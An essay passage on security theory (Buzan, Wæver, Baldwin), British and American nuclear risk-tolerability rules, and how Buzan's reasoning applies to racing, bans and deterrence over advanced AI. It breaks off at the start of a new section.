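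This makes asteroids a good test of whether people respond to the average. Apparently they don't, and Buzan's earlier factors partly explain why. An undetected asteroid has no specific identity and no known date, and no disaster of this kind is in living memory. The yearly probability is tiny, so any one generation that ignores the problem will almost certainly suffer no harm.

An issue can stay below Buzan's threshold for immediate action while people work steadily to reduce the risk. Governments have paid astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids for decades, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and changed its orbit. The money came from ordinary budgets, and nobody declared an emergency. That may be the right response to a danger that is unlikely to arrive soon. Complacency would mean doing too little about the danger, whether or not anyone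 has securitized it.

### A fact or a political decision?

Buzan's talk of paranoia and complacency makes sense only if people can be wrong about threats, which means threats must be more than what people say they are. That idea looks incompatible with the theory he developed with Wæver, in which an issue becomes a matter of security because people accept it as one.

*The Meaning of Security*, a book chapter, makes a strong case that security is an objective condition. Most passengers on the *Titanic* wrongly believed that the ship was unsinkable. People make the opposite mistake about commercial flights, which are safer than they think. To feel secure is to believe, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, so the feeling depends on the idea of an objective condition, not the other way round. The chapter also argues that if security were only a state of mind, governments would have reason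 to spend money on irrational phobias while neglecting things that were really in danger.

Wæver took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it one, and he thought that all attempts to identify the people's "objective interests" behind such declarations had failed. His concern was a power that leaders can claim whether or not the danger is real.

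In the interview, Buzan described two ways of studying security, the traditional analysis of objective threats and the study of how people construct threats, and said he was interested in comparing their results. He thought the Soviet threat had probably been real as well as widely accepted. When the Cold War ended, the language of threat disappeared within four or five years. He used this as an example of desecuritization, the process by which people stop treating something as an emergency. Asteroids are better evidence for the power of language, because the Soviet Union disappeared at about the same time as the language of threat, whereas the danger from asteroids stayed much the same and still nobody labelled them a threat.

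The two views are compatible if they answer different questions. Suppose a river is rising behind an embankment. The height of the water and the strength of the embankment are facts, even if engineers disagree about them. It is a political decision whether the authorities may force people from their homes, take over private boats and ignore the usual rules on spending. That decision should depend heavily on the facts, since it would be foolish to order an evacuation in a drought, but measuring the water cannot settle how much freedom people should give up to be safe from it.

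Military coups show why the decision needs separate scrutiny. In a reflection on Buzan's work, the Institute for Peace and Security Studies in Addis Ababa (IPSS, 2026) cites the recent coups in the Sahel, which officers justified partly by pointing to foreign influence and the failures of civilian governments. Those complaints could be accurate without making military rule the right remedy. Someone who treats the whole matter as a question of fact may accept the coup because they accept the complaints.

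Buzan gives no rule for making the decision well. He told his interviewer that certain knowledge is never available in the social world, and that people bring different values to the argument and have to decide on imperfect evidence. He described his approach as analytical, not normative, meaning that he studied how other people decided what counted as an emergency and did not argue for his own view. The factors in *People, States and Fear* are more help to a government, since they at least indicate what to consider, but even there he left it to politics to settle when a threat demands immediate action.

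### Why Wæver preferred ordinary politics

Wæver thought much writing on security was wrong to assume that more security is better, because calling something a security issue gives the state special powers, and the state's leaders decide when to use that label. He quoted Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that whoever is responsible for peace and defence must also judge what threatens them and what to do about it. People in power can therefore use the label for their own purposes, and Wæver doubted that anyone could easily prevent this.

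His main evidence came from the communist states of Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Their governments feared unrest at home and saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible danger. Reformers had to keep their demands below the level at which the authorities would declare a threat to the state and suppress the reformers. Over time, reformers and Western governments tried to raise that level through negotiation, so that more kinds of activity would count as normal.

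West Germany's policy towards the East followed this reasoning, and Wæver summed up its aim as "less security, more politics!" Chancellor Willy Brandt accepted the existing order in Europe for the time being, hoping eventually to overcome it. By removing some of the threats that Eastern governments feared, he removed some of their excuses for repression. Negotiations over human rights served the same purpose, since they were partly about which contacts between East and West a government could still treat as interference.

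Wæver had not predicted how the process would end in 1989. Earlier crises had passed when a new leader called the ruling elite to order. This time nobody wanted to do so, and the regimes collapsed from the centre. Wæver saw this as a failed speech act. He thought the milder political climate of the 1970s and 1980s had helped make the failure possible, but he did not claim that it had directly caused the revolutions.

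He also argued that security and insecurity are not opposites, because both involve a security problem. In his terms, people are insecure when they have no response to the problem and secure when they have taken measures against it. Both conditions are worse than a third, in which there is no security problem and nobody thinks in terms of security. France and Germany, for example, do not keep troops facing each other across the Rhine, and neither government would call the absence of those troops a defence policy.

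Wæver applied the same reasoning to the environment. Buzan had noted that the language of national security mobilises people well, and that environmental dangers might be large enough to need urgent and unprecedented action. Wæver replied that people also associate the word "security" with the state and with defence against an enemy. A government that treats pollution as an attack may turn to the institutions it uses against attackers, which may be no good at reducing pollution.

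Wæver's case for ordinary politics is strongest where leaders face few checks. The Eastern European governments had no free elections or independent courts that could reject a false claim of emergency. Democracies have both, though the Iraq war suggests that these checks do not always work. Wæver left room for emergency action, since he accepted that a country needs enough military strength to resist an invading army. Some threats also leave very little time for ordinary politics.

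The preference became less prominent as the theory developed. McDonald finds that the later work still treats securitization as a failure of normal politics, and usually as a change for the worse, but focuses more on explaining how it happens. This suits Buzan's wish to remain an analyst, but it gives readers little guidance on when emergency powers are justified.

### What critics found missing

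McDonald's main complaint is that the theory is too narrow. Buzan and Wæver concentrate on what political leaders say, the moment when they say it, and threats as the only source of ideas about security. McDonald accepts that the theory captures something important but objects to the habit of using it as a complete account of how security issues arise.

His best example is the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that rescued more than 400 asylum seekers on their way to Australia in August 2001. The Australian government sent its forces to stop the ship and set aside parts of international refugee law, while senior ministers described asylum seekers as an immediate threat. The public largely accepted this. It looks like a perfect securitization, completed within a few weeks.

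But the process had started years before. The nationalist politician Pauline Hanson had been campaigning against immigration since the mid-1990s, and the government had already set up detention centres for asylum seekers. Looking only at August and September 2001 would miss most of what had made the blockade acceptable. McDonald also cites Didier Bigo, who argues that police and border officials can turn migration into a security matter through routine checks and surveillance, without any dramatic speech.

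It is also hard to say when a securitization occurs. Before the Iraq war, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent months describing Saddam Hussein's weapons programme as an imminent danger. Parliament then voted for war, and the troops went in. McDonald shows that one could date the securitization to any of these events, depending on which part of Buzan and Wæver's work one follows.

Balzacq and colleagues concentrate on the audience. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) argues that an argument about an existential threat has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, but it does not say how to measure resonance. Some researchers have used a change of policy as the sign that an audience has agreed. Policies can change a little or a lot, so researchers still have to decide how much change counts as agreement.

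It may also be unclear who the audience is. Balzacq and colleagues report Paul Roe's finding that Blair had two audiences when he tried to securitize Iraq. He won Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. Whether he succeeded therefore depends on which audience counts, though the invasion went ahead regardless.

Wæver has conceded part of this criticism, accepting that the term "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the people whose agreement gives a leader the power to act, which in Blair's case was Parliament. This is sensible because it ties acceptance to something observers can check. But it also means a government may securitize an issue against the wishes of most citizens, so the word "acceptance" sounds more democratic than it should.

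*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) partly anticipated the complaint about context. It listed conditions that help a claim to succeed, such as the speaker's position and a history of similar threats. Buzan had also allowed for history in *People, States and Fear*. McDonald replies that these conditions remain marginal to the theory and explain little. In *Regions and Powers* (2003), Buzan and Wæver looked for securitization in the emergency measures themselves. This gives researchers something definite to find, but they can identify an emergency only once it has begun.

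McDonald also criticises securitization theory on moral grounds. If security is something that powerful people declare, the theory overlooks those who cannot make themselves heard. He reports Lene Hansen's argument that it leaves out women whose suffering nobody in authority names as a security problem. It also leaves out groups that use the language of security against the state. In the 1990s, for example, Amnesty International campaigned against abuses of Turkey's Kurdish population under the title *No Security Without Human Rights*. The campaigners wanted to change what security meant, whereas Wæver hoped to hear less about it.

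Rita Abrahamsen, another scholar whom McDonald cites, raises an objection that bears directly on how much risk to allow. She argues that the theory treats politics as either normal or exceptional, with no gradations. People may regard something as a risk long before anyone presents it as a threat to survival, and they manage it differently at each stage. The replies about audiences and context do not address this objection. In *People, States and Fear*, Buzan at least included serious but routine threats. The later theory places those threats in normal politics, alongside everything else that is not an emergency.

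### An emergency threshold

Buzan changed his mind about how to study threats, but all these works describe an emergency threshold. In the 1991 article, threats above it warrant emergency action and possibly force. In the 1998 book, they take an issue outside the normal rules. In the interview, they are the reason for extreme measures.

A tolerability limit, which marks when an activity is too dangerous to allow, has to take into account how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what benefits the activity brings and who bears the risk. Buzan's factors cover only the first two. He had little reason to include benefits, since a hostile army brings none to the country it threatens.

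A government can refuse to tolerate a threat without treating it as a security issue, because ordinary politics includes bans. Many governments banned leaded petrol once they understood that it harmed children's health, but they did so through normal legislation, so on Buzan's account lead was never a security issue.

The popular summary is therefore accurate only if "tolerate" means "deal with by ordinary means". With that meaning, it fits both *People, States and Fear* and the later theory. It does not support the idea that Buzan offers a method for deciding how large a risk people should live with, such as the chance of catastrophe a company may accept when it releases an AI model.

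## How much security is enough, and how do safety regulators decide?

Buzan noticed the question of how much risk may remain when there is no emergency but didn't answer it. In *People, States and Fear*, he wrote that the word "security" implies an absolute condition, and that treating it as a matter of degree raises "objectively unanswerable" questions about how much is enough. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, replied that people should treat security as a matter of degree precisely because doing so raises these questions. Economists had long worked on such questions because they study how to divide limited resources among competing aims.

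### Security as a matter of degree

David Baldwin, an American political scientist, built his article on a 1952 essay by Arnold Wolfers. Buzan liked to recall Wolfers's warning about the vagueness of "national security", but Wolfers had not dismissed the idea. He defined security as the absence of threats to acquired values, meaning the things a country already has and wants to keep, and he thought a country could have more or less of it. Baldwin quotes an American general of the period, Jacob Devers, who held instead that a country that is only half secure is not secure at all.

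Baldwin changed Wolfers's definition to "a low probability of damage to acquired values" because building codes make people safer without preventing earthquakes. The new wording also makes security similar to what safety regulators mean by low risk, since both depend on how likely a harm is and what it would damage.

*The Meaning of ‘Security’* also uses the *Titanic* to argue that a complete absence of danger can only be temporary. No iceberg threatened the ship on the morning of 14 April 1912, but one did just before midnight. Even a much better ship could have met a rogue wave or suffered a boiler explosion. On this view, nothing is ever absolutely safe, so people aim for a level of safety that they consider good enough. The chapter gives the example of international standards for protecting data. The experts who wrote them knew of better methods, but most organisations could not afford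 those, so the standards reflect a judgement about cost.

### Baldwin's seven questions

The claim that a country or a town should be "secure" leaves a lot unspecified. Baldwin lists seven questions that would make it definite. The answers in the table are for an imaginary town deciding whether to build a sea wall.

| Question | The town's answer |
|---|---|
| Security for whom? | The people who live in the town |
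| For which values? | Their lives and homes |
| How much? | A flood no more than once in 1,000 years, on average |
| From what threats? | Storms at sea, but not burst water mains |
| By what means? | A wall, though the town could also raise its houses or move |
| At what cost? | £1 million a year that could have gone to the hospital |
| Over what period? | The next 50 years |

Baldwin doesn't insist on specifying all seven every time. People can usually discuss security sensibly once they know whose security is at stake, what they want to protect, from what, and to what degree. To compare policies, they also need to know the means, the cost and the period. The period matters because a good policy for this year may be a bad one for the next twenty. For example, a fierce dog and a high fence will keep the neighbours out, but making friends with them may be better in the long run.

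### What a little more security is worth

The hardest of the seven questions is how much security to seek, and Baldwin considers three ways to answer it. Some writers put security before everything else, arguing that nobody can enjoy freedom or prosperity without it. Baldwin replies that the same is true of air, water and food. Prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they went out to find food, so they were willing to give up some safety for something they wanted more. Other writers call security one of several core values. This view is less extreme, but if core values always come first, a government could never justify spending anything on other values.

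Baldwin prefers to ask how much a little more security is worth, given how much people already have. A glass of water, for example, is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. A government should therefore spend more on security only while the next pound does more good there than it would elsewhere.

The sea wall shows how this produces a definite answer. Suppose a flood would do £100 million of damage and, without a wall, there is a 1 in 10 chance of one each year. The average loss is £10 million a year. Each metre of wall makes a flood ten times less likely and costs £500,000 a year. The first metre saves £9 million a year on average, the second saves £900,000 and the third only £90,000. The town should build two metres, leaving a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood each year. It accepts that risk because the money for a third metre would do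 more good elsewhere.

Baldwin thinks Buzan made this kind of reasoning harder. He complains that *People, States and Fear* mentions cost only in passing and never mentions diminishing returns. He also objects that Buzan reserves the "security" label for urgent concerns. If security is urgent by definition, the definition already settles whether it is worth more than a hospital. He also suspects Buzan of using "essentially contested concept" as an excuse for not defining his terms.

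Baldwin's complaint about cost is fair, but his complaint about urgency is only partly fair, because Buzan was trying to say when a threat justifies exceptional measures, and that requires some idea of urgency. Buzan also recognised trivial threats, though he did not think they belonged to national security. The two were largely using the word "security" for different problems.

Baldwin's method also has gaps. It assumes that each addition to security is worth less than the one before, but half a sea wall may be useless until the other half is built. It needs some way to compare lives with money, which he doesn't provide. It can also approve an arrangement that is good on average but terrible for a few people, such as building the cheapest wall when it protects most of the town by diverting the water into one street. The people in that street could reasonably object that nobody should have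 to live with so much danger, whatever the others gain.

### The British scheme

HSE, the British safety regulator, has had to deal with that objection in practice. Its scheme began with the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. In 1986 the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. According to HSE's guide to nuclear risk, people had until then tended to leave the subject to experts, some of whom thought the public only wanted to hear that there was no risk.

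In its 2001 guide, HSE describes three principles that regulators use. A regulator may hold that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and limit the risk that any individual can face. It may compare the costs of a precaution with its benefits, as Baldwin would. Or it may require the best available technology. HSE finds fault with each principle when used alone. Fixed limits encourage regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs and benefits sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best technology everywhere would mean that furniture workshops had to be as clean as medicine factories.

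HSE combined the principles by dividing risks into three regions. The unacceptable region lies above the tolerability limit, and HSE allows activities there only for exceptional reasons, such as when firefighters briefly take such risks to save lives. The tolerable region lies below the limit, and an operator there must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. The broadly acceptable region is the lowest, and the legal duty to take reasonable precautions still applies there.

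"Reasonably practicable" means that an operator must pay for a precaution unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove. This weights the comparison towards safety, and more heavily as the risk approaches the limit.

Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant, that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, and that a new valve would halve the risk. The valve would prevent an average of 0.025 deaths a year (1,000 × 1/40,000), or one death over 40 years. When HSE revised its nuclear guide in 1992, the Department of Transport valued preventing a death at £660,000, which HSE treated as a minimum. If the valve costs £1 million, it would fail a straightforward comparison of costs and benefits. Under HSE's test the operator would probably still have to install it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate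 when the risk is as high as half the limit. This is uncertain because neither HSE nor the courts had ever fixed how far a cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

### Where the numbers come from

HSE attaches figures to the boundaries only for risks of death. It calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense.

| Chance per year | What it marks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
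| 1 in 1,000 that a given worker dies | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 that a given member of the public dies | Upper limit for people who have a risk imposed on them | Ten times stricter than the limit for workers |
| 1 in 1,000,000 that a given person dies | Top of the broadly acceptable region | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life |
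| 1 in 5,000 that an accident kills 50 or more people | Upper limit for a single major industrial site | A study of Canvey Island, on the Thames |

HSE compares the limit for the public with the risk of dying on the roads. The comparison is about right, since 5,000 road deaths a year in a population of roughly 57 million is 1 in 11,400. HSE compares the broadly acceptable level with the risk of electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, or roughly 1 in 1.4 million.

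These yearly risks add up over a lifetime. A worker who spent 40 years at the limit for workers would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job (1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039). Someone who lived for 80 years at the limit for the public would have a 0.8% chance of dying from that one source. At the broadly acceptable level, the chance over 80 years would be about 1 in 12,500.

In practice, few people face risks near HSE's limits for individuals, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. Most of the safety comes from the duty to keep reducing risk and from established good practice, such as putting a guard on a machine. HSE expects the guard to be there even if someone uses the machine for only five minutes and a calculation would show a tiny risk.

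The limits also vary with how easily people can avoid the risk. After an inquiry into another proposed nuclear station, at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations because their designers could achieve it. HSE uses the same figure when it advises councils about housing near chemical plants, and normally opposes any significant development where the risk to a resident would be higher. Refusing permission for a house costs far less than rebuilding a chemical works.

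### One person's risk and society's

A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the number of people who may die at once. Two plants might each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an explosion that would kill all their neighbours. If one has 10 neighbours and the other has 10,000, every neighbour faces the same individual risk, a tenth of the limit for the public. But an explosion at the second plant would kill 10,000 people, making it one of the worst disasters in British history.

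HSE calls the danger of such an event "societal risk". It observes that people take one accident that kills a hundred people more seriously than a hundred accidents that kill one each, partly because a disaster also destroys property, disrupts ordinary life and makes people doubt whoever was responsible for safety. In a supermarket beside a chemical works, for example, each shopper stays for an hour or so and runs almost no risk, but there are always people in the shop. When HSE advises on planning, it counts a shop with 100 customers at its busiest as equivalent to ten houses.

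To compare societal risks, engineers draw a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. They list the accidents that could happen at a site and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For every number of deaths, N, they add up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least that many people to get F. They plot F against N, normally on axes where each step is a tenfold increase, and compare the curve with a limit line.

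HSE's criterion gives only one point on such a line, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. A simple way to extend it is to require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a tenth as frequent. On this kind of chart, that rule is a straight line with a slope of −1, along which F multiplied by N is constant (here 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01).

Suppose three kinds of accident could happen at a site. The first would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. The second would kill 100 and has a 1 in 20,000 chance, and the third would kill 1,000 and has a 1 in 50,000 chance.

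| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00057 | 0.001 | Within the limit |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | Within the limit |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | Twice the limit |

The site meets HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more, since their combined frequency is 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,000. The curve shows that the largest accident is the problem, which someone who checked only the 50-death criterion would have missed.

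The slope is as much a moral choice as a technical one. A government that thinks large disasters are especially bad can choose a steeper line. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less frequent. The Netherlands has used such a line.

HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 comes from Canvey Island, where oil and chemical installations stood close to people's homes. HSE studied the danger and required improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after reports on it had gone to Parliament. HSE has since attached different numbers of deaths to the figure. An appendix to the 1992 guide gives 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 500 people, while the main text refers to more than 1,500 "casualties", which may include the injured. The 2001 guide gives 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths. On a line with a slope of −1, the 2001 version is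 ten times stricter than the one in the appendix, so anyone who uses the figure should say which version they mean. HSE also warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, instead compared nuclear risk with the other risks of American life. It set out its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

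An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000, so the first goal works out to 1 in 2 million. The yearly chance of dying of cancer was about 1 in 500, so the second goal is 1 in 500,000.

The first goal is numerically 200 times stricter than the British limit of 1 in 10,000, but the British figure is a maximum, and HSE expects operators to do much better. The American figures are targets, and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing one. The legal minimum in the United States is "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must require whatever it costs. It may consider cost only when it asks for improvements beyond that. So both countries set a minimum that applies regardless of cost, and regulators weigh costs only above it. The resulting risks may also be similar. HSE estimated that the risk of a fatal cancer from an accident, even for someone living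 quite near a modern British station, should be rather less than 1 in a million a year.

Tying the goals to everyday risks makes them easy to explain, but it means that the same rule would permit more dangerous reactors in a country with more dangerous roads. The goals also limit the risk to the average person near the plant, so they don't become stricter when more people live there, and they don't cover farmland or towns that people might have to abandon.

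The risk to a neighbour is very difficult to calculate, so the NRC often relies on stand-ins. Two common ones are that each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of severe core damage, and less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a large early release of radioactivity. A hundred reactors that exactly met the first figure would have about one case of core damage a century on average.

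HSE had the same difficulty. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern British reactors. By 1992 it had concluded that it could not say how many reactors would be too many, because utilities would propose them one at a time and nobody knew the risks of future designs. It instead set a limit for each plant, which is easier to enforce but lets the total risk grow with every plant added.

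### What these schemes depend on

To apply a limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator needs a way to estimate the risk. For common accidents, it can count deaths. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for that, so engineers use records of similar equipment to estimate how often each valve, pump or power supply fails, then work out which combinations of failures would release radioactivity. They add margins for what they may have missed.

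The method is weakest where past failures are of little use in predicting future ones. HSE accepted in 1992 that nobody could predict exactly how often operators would misunderstand what was happening in a reactor, as they did at Three Mile Island. Software was also a problem, because a program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone can test. HSE held that nobody could justifiably claim that a complex safety program would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Modern British reactors therefore also had to have a simpler, hard-wired system that could shut them down if the software failed.

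HSE also has a procedure for hazards whose likelihood or consequences are unknown. If nobody knows how likely an accident is, its assessors assume that it will happen and concentrate on the consequences. They assign assumed consequences to the hazard when those are unknown too. HSE adds that society may regard some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme, but it gives no figure for how extreme they must be.

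Someone must also have the power to refuse permission. A British nuclear operator needs a licence before construction begins, and inspectors can withhold consent at each later stage. Operators also need permission to restart their reactors after periodic maintenance shutdowns. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a plant is dangerous, because the operator has to make the case that it is safe.

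Finally, the limits need some form of public consent, since HSE leaves the final judgement to Parliament and the public. Its figures went through public consultation, and an inquiry into a real proposal examined them. This gives people who object a way to be heard and to change the rules, though it isn't the same as asking each neighbour for permission.

### The main objections

Many people distrust the numbers. An estimate of 1 in a million a year for an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. HSE admits that its figures are broad estimates. It sometimes uses such calculations only to compare a site's existing risk with the reduction that new precautions would bring, which doesn't require the absolute level to be right. That works for choosing between two valves, but it is less convincing when a regulator has to decide whether a plant falls above or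 below a limit. *Risk quantification used decision making* quotes John Rimington, who led HSE when it revised the nuclear guide, as saying that tolerability "depends upon our ability to quantify and compare risks". If so, the idea is hard to apply where risks can't be quantified and compared.

HSE's decision to base its limit for workers on what workers "ordinarily accepted" is also questionable. Miners and roofers may have taken dangerous jobs because they had no better ones, and a risk isn't fair just because people put up with it. HSE can reply that the limit is only a ceiling, and that the duty to reduce risk continues below it. That reply is sound as long as inspectors enforce the duty, since without enforcement the ceiling would be workers' only protection.

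F-N lines can give strange results. Suppose one site lies exactly on the limit line, with a chance of 0.0009 a year of an accident that kills 10 people, 0.00009 of one that kills 100 and 0.00001 of one that kills 1,000. It passes, with an average of 0.028 deaths a year. Another site's only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a chance of 0.00002 a year. It fails, although its average is lower, at 0.02 deaths a year. That result may suit someone who especially fears large disasters, but the expert committee that took a line with a slope of −1 from the Canvey study had made no specific adjustment for such fears. HSE says only that the method has drawbacks and is helpful "if used sensibly", which suggests using the line to find sites that need a closer look, not to accept or reject them automatically.

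The liveliest dispute in Britain is about cost. In 2025 the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes the task as finding a way to build nuclear projects better "without compromising safety". The taskforce's interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) complained that people interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that encouraged risk aversion and added to cost and delay. Its final report proposed dropping the test of gross disproportion and asking only what is proportionate to the risk. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* points out that a court had already called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Under the proposed rule, the operator in the earlier example might not have to buy the £1 million valve.

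Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new nuclear station in Suffolk, told the taskforce in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that British nuclear regulation was already generally proportionate. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study energy policy at the University of Sussex, argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government has played down the safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives.

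Both sides could appeal to Baldwin. The reformers want regulators to ask whether the next pound spent on safety is worth it, as he recommended. But he also thought people should count what they give up when they choose a policy, and Stirling and Johnstone's complaint rests on that point. Letting the upper limit on risk move with the benefits would be a more basic change. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *A challenge to the whole industry*, the taskforce wanted to redefine tolerability in light of "the societal demand" for what the nuclear sector produces. HSE had always considered benefits in the tolerable region. If benefits could also raise the upper limit, people living near a plant would lose a protection that was supposed to hold however much others gained.

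The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but has been slow to carry them out. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that only 10 had made significant progress by late September 2026, and that clarifications of how to define risk were among the items more than 90 days late.

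## Does Buzan's reasoning hold when the threat is not a rival state?

A nuclear regulator works inside one country, under a government that can shut a reactor down. Buzan's argument about power, peace and security concerned relations between countries, where no government has that kind of authority over the others. Advanced AI involves both settings, because private companies build it under national law and governments compete over it. Some of the worst outcomes would come from systems that no government meant to use against anyone. Some parts of Buzan's argument apply to AI better than others.

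### Racing, prohibition and managed rivalry

The power view has a clear counterpart in the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, could spend six months on alignment without losing its lead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he wants to protect the "free world", represented by the United States.

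Aschenbrenner only partly fits Buzan's description of the power view. In that view the struggle between states never ends, because whenever one gains an advantage the others try to catch up, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a race that ends. He also takes loss of control seriously, while Buzan's Realists worry mainly about other states. But Buzan's chief criticism of the power view still applies. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, they have strong reason to hurry, steal the technology or sabotage it, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to give the United States time to work on safety.

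The closest equivalent to the peace view is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Like Buzan's advocates of peace, they want to remove the source of the danger rather than live with it. The comparison is again inexact, because the signatories did not propose to ban all AI or to put a government above states, and their prohibition could end. It has more in common with a moratorium on one type of weapon than with general disarmament.

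Buzan would probably have objected that states won't adopt a ban on superintelligence because it doesn't sufficiently reflect what they want. This objection was stronger against disarmament, which may make a country easier to attack. A country loses nothing it could have used by giving up an uncontrollable machine. The ban's prospects therefore depend on whether governments think they could control superintelligence.

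In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a managed rivalry between states. They assume, as Buzan did, that states with no authority above them will go on competing, and they doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can change this. In their account, a state that is about to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Since every government can foresee this, none dares to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what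 happens inside them.

This resembles the nuclear balance that Buzan hoped would paralyse the major powers, but it may be less stable. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but a state that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to act before it succeeds. That gives the state a reason to strike early, and it may have to guess how close the project is. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that leaders might be tempted to act before they lose the chance. Their strategy also includes AI-enabled weapons and keeping the Western world ahead, which belong to the power view. An agreement among developers on how far to go, like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, is closer to Buzan's idea of making everyone safer without making anyone more afraid.

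### Can governments limit the knowledge?

Buzan thought it politically impossible to suppress the knowledge of how to build weapons, because that would require an "ideology of arcadianism", a drastic return to a simpler life. If the same is true of AI, a ban on superintelligence will fail no matter how many people sign it.

There is a good case that it is true. Researchers have published the basic methods for training large models, many engineers know how to use them, and the methods keep improving. Suppose each year's improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds. A system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 412), few enough to fit in one ordinary building. A government that enforced its ban by capping the size of training runs would have to lower the cap every year, and would eventually be looking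 for very small facilities.

A trained model is also easier to pass on than a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence about the Soviet bomb showed that documents alone don't convey the skill of making one. Copying a model takes little skill, because its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a computer file. A thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than its makers used to train it.

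The case for limits depends on those chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with uranium, because states that secured uranium could enforce rules and restrict the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location. Advanced chip production depends heavily on Taiwan, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. In his argument about weapons, Buzan assumed that states could quickly replace any hardware they gave up. A country without factories for advanced chips can't do that, because such factories take years to build.

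The harder problem is that the same chips, like the civilian goods Buzan feared states would turn into weapons, also have legal uses. Under a ban on training superintelligence, companies would still use an enormous number of suitable chips to answer customers' questions, and a government could break the ban by switching some of them to training. Inspectors would have to notice the switch before the training finished. Monthly checks would make the ban workable if a training run took four months, but not if it took two weeks.

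Skill may still be a barrier too. Kapoor and colleagues have been testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. As long as agents fall short at this research, someone who steals a model still needs a skilled team to build its successor. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and the results could change quickly.

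Buzan's claim therefore rules out any ban that depends on people forgetting how to build AI, and probably any permanent ban, but not a limit on the largest training runs for some years. Such a limit might be enough for the signatories of the Statement, since they asked for a delay, but only if somebody uses the time to make the systems safer.

### What changes when nobody intends the harm

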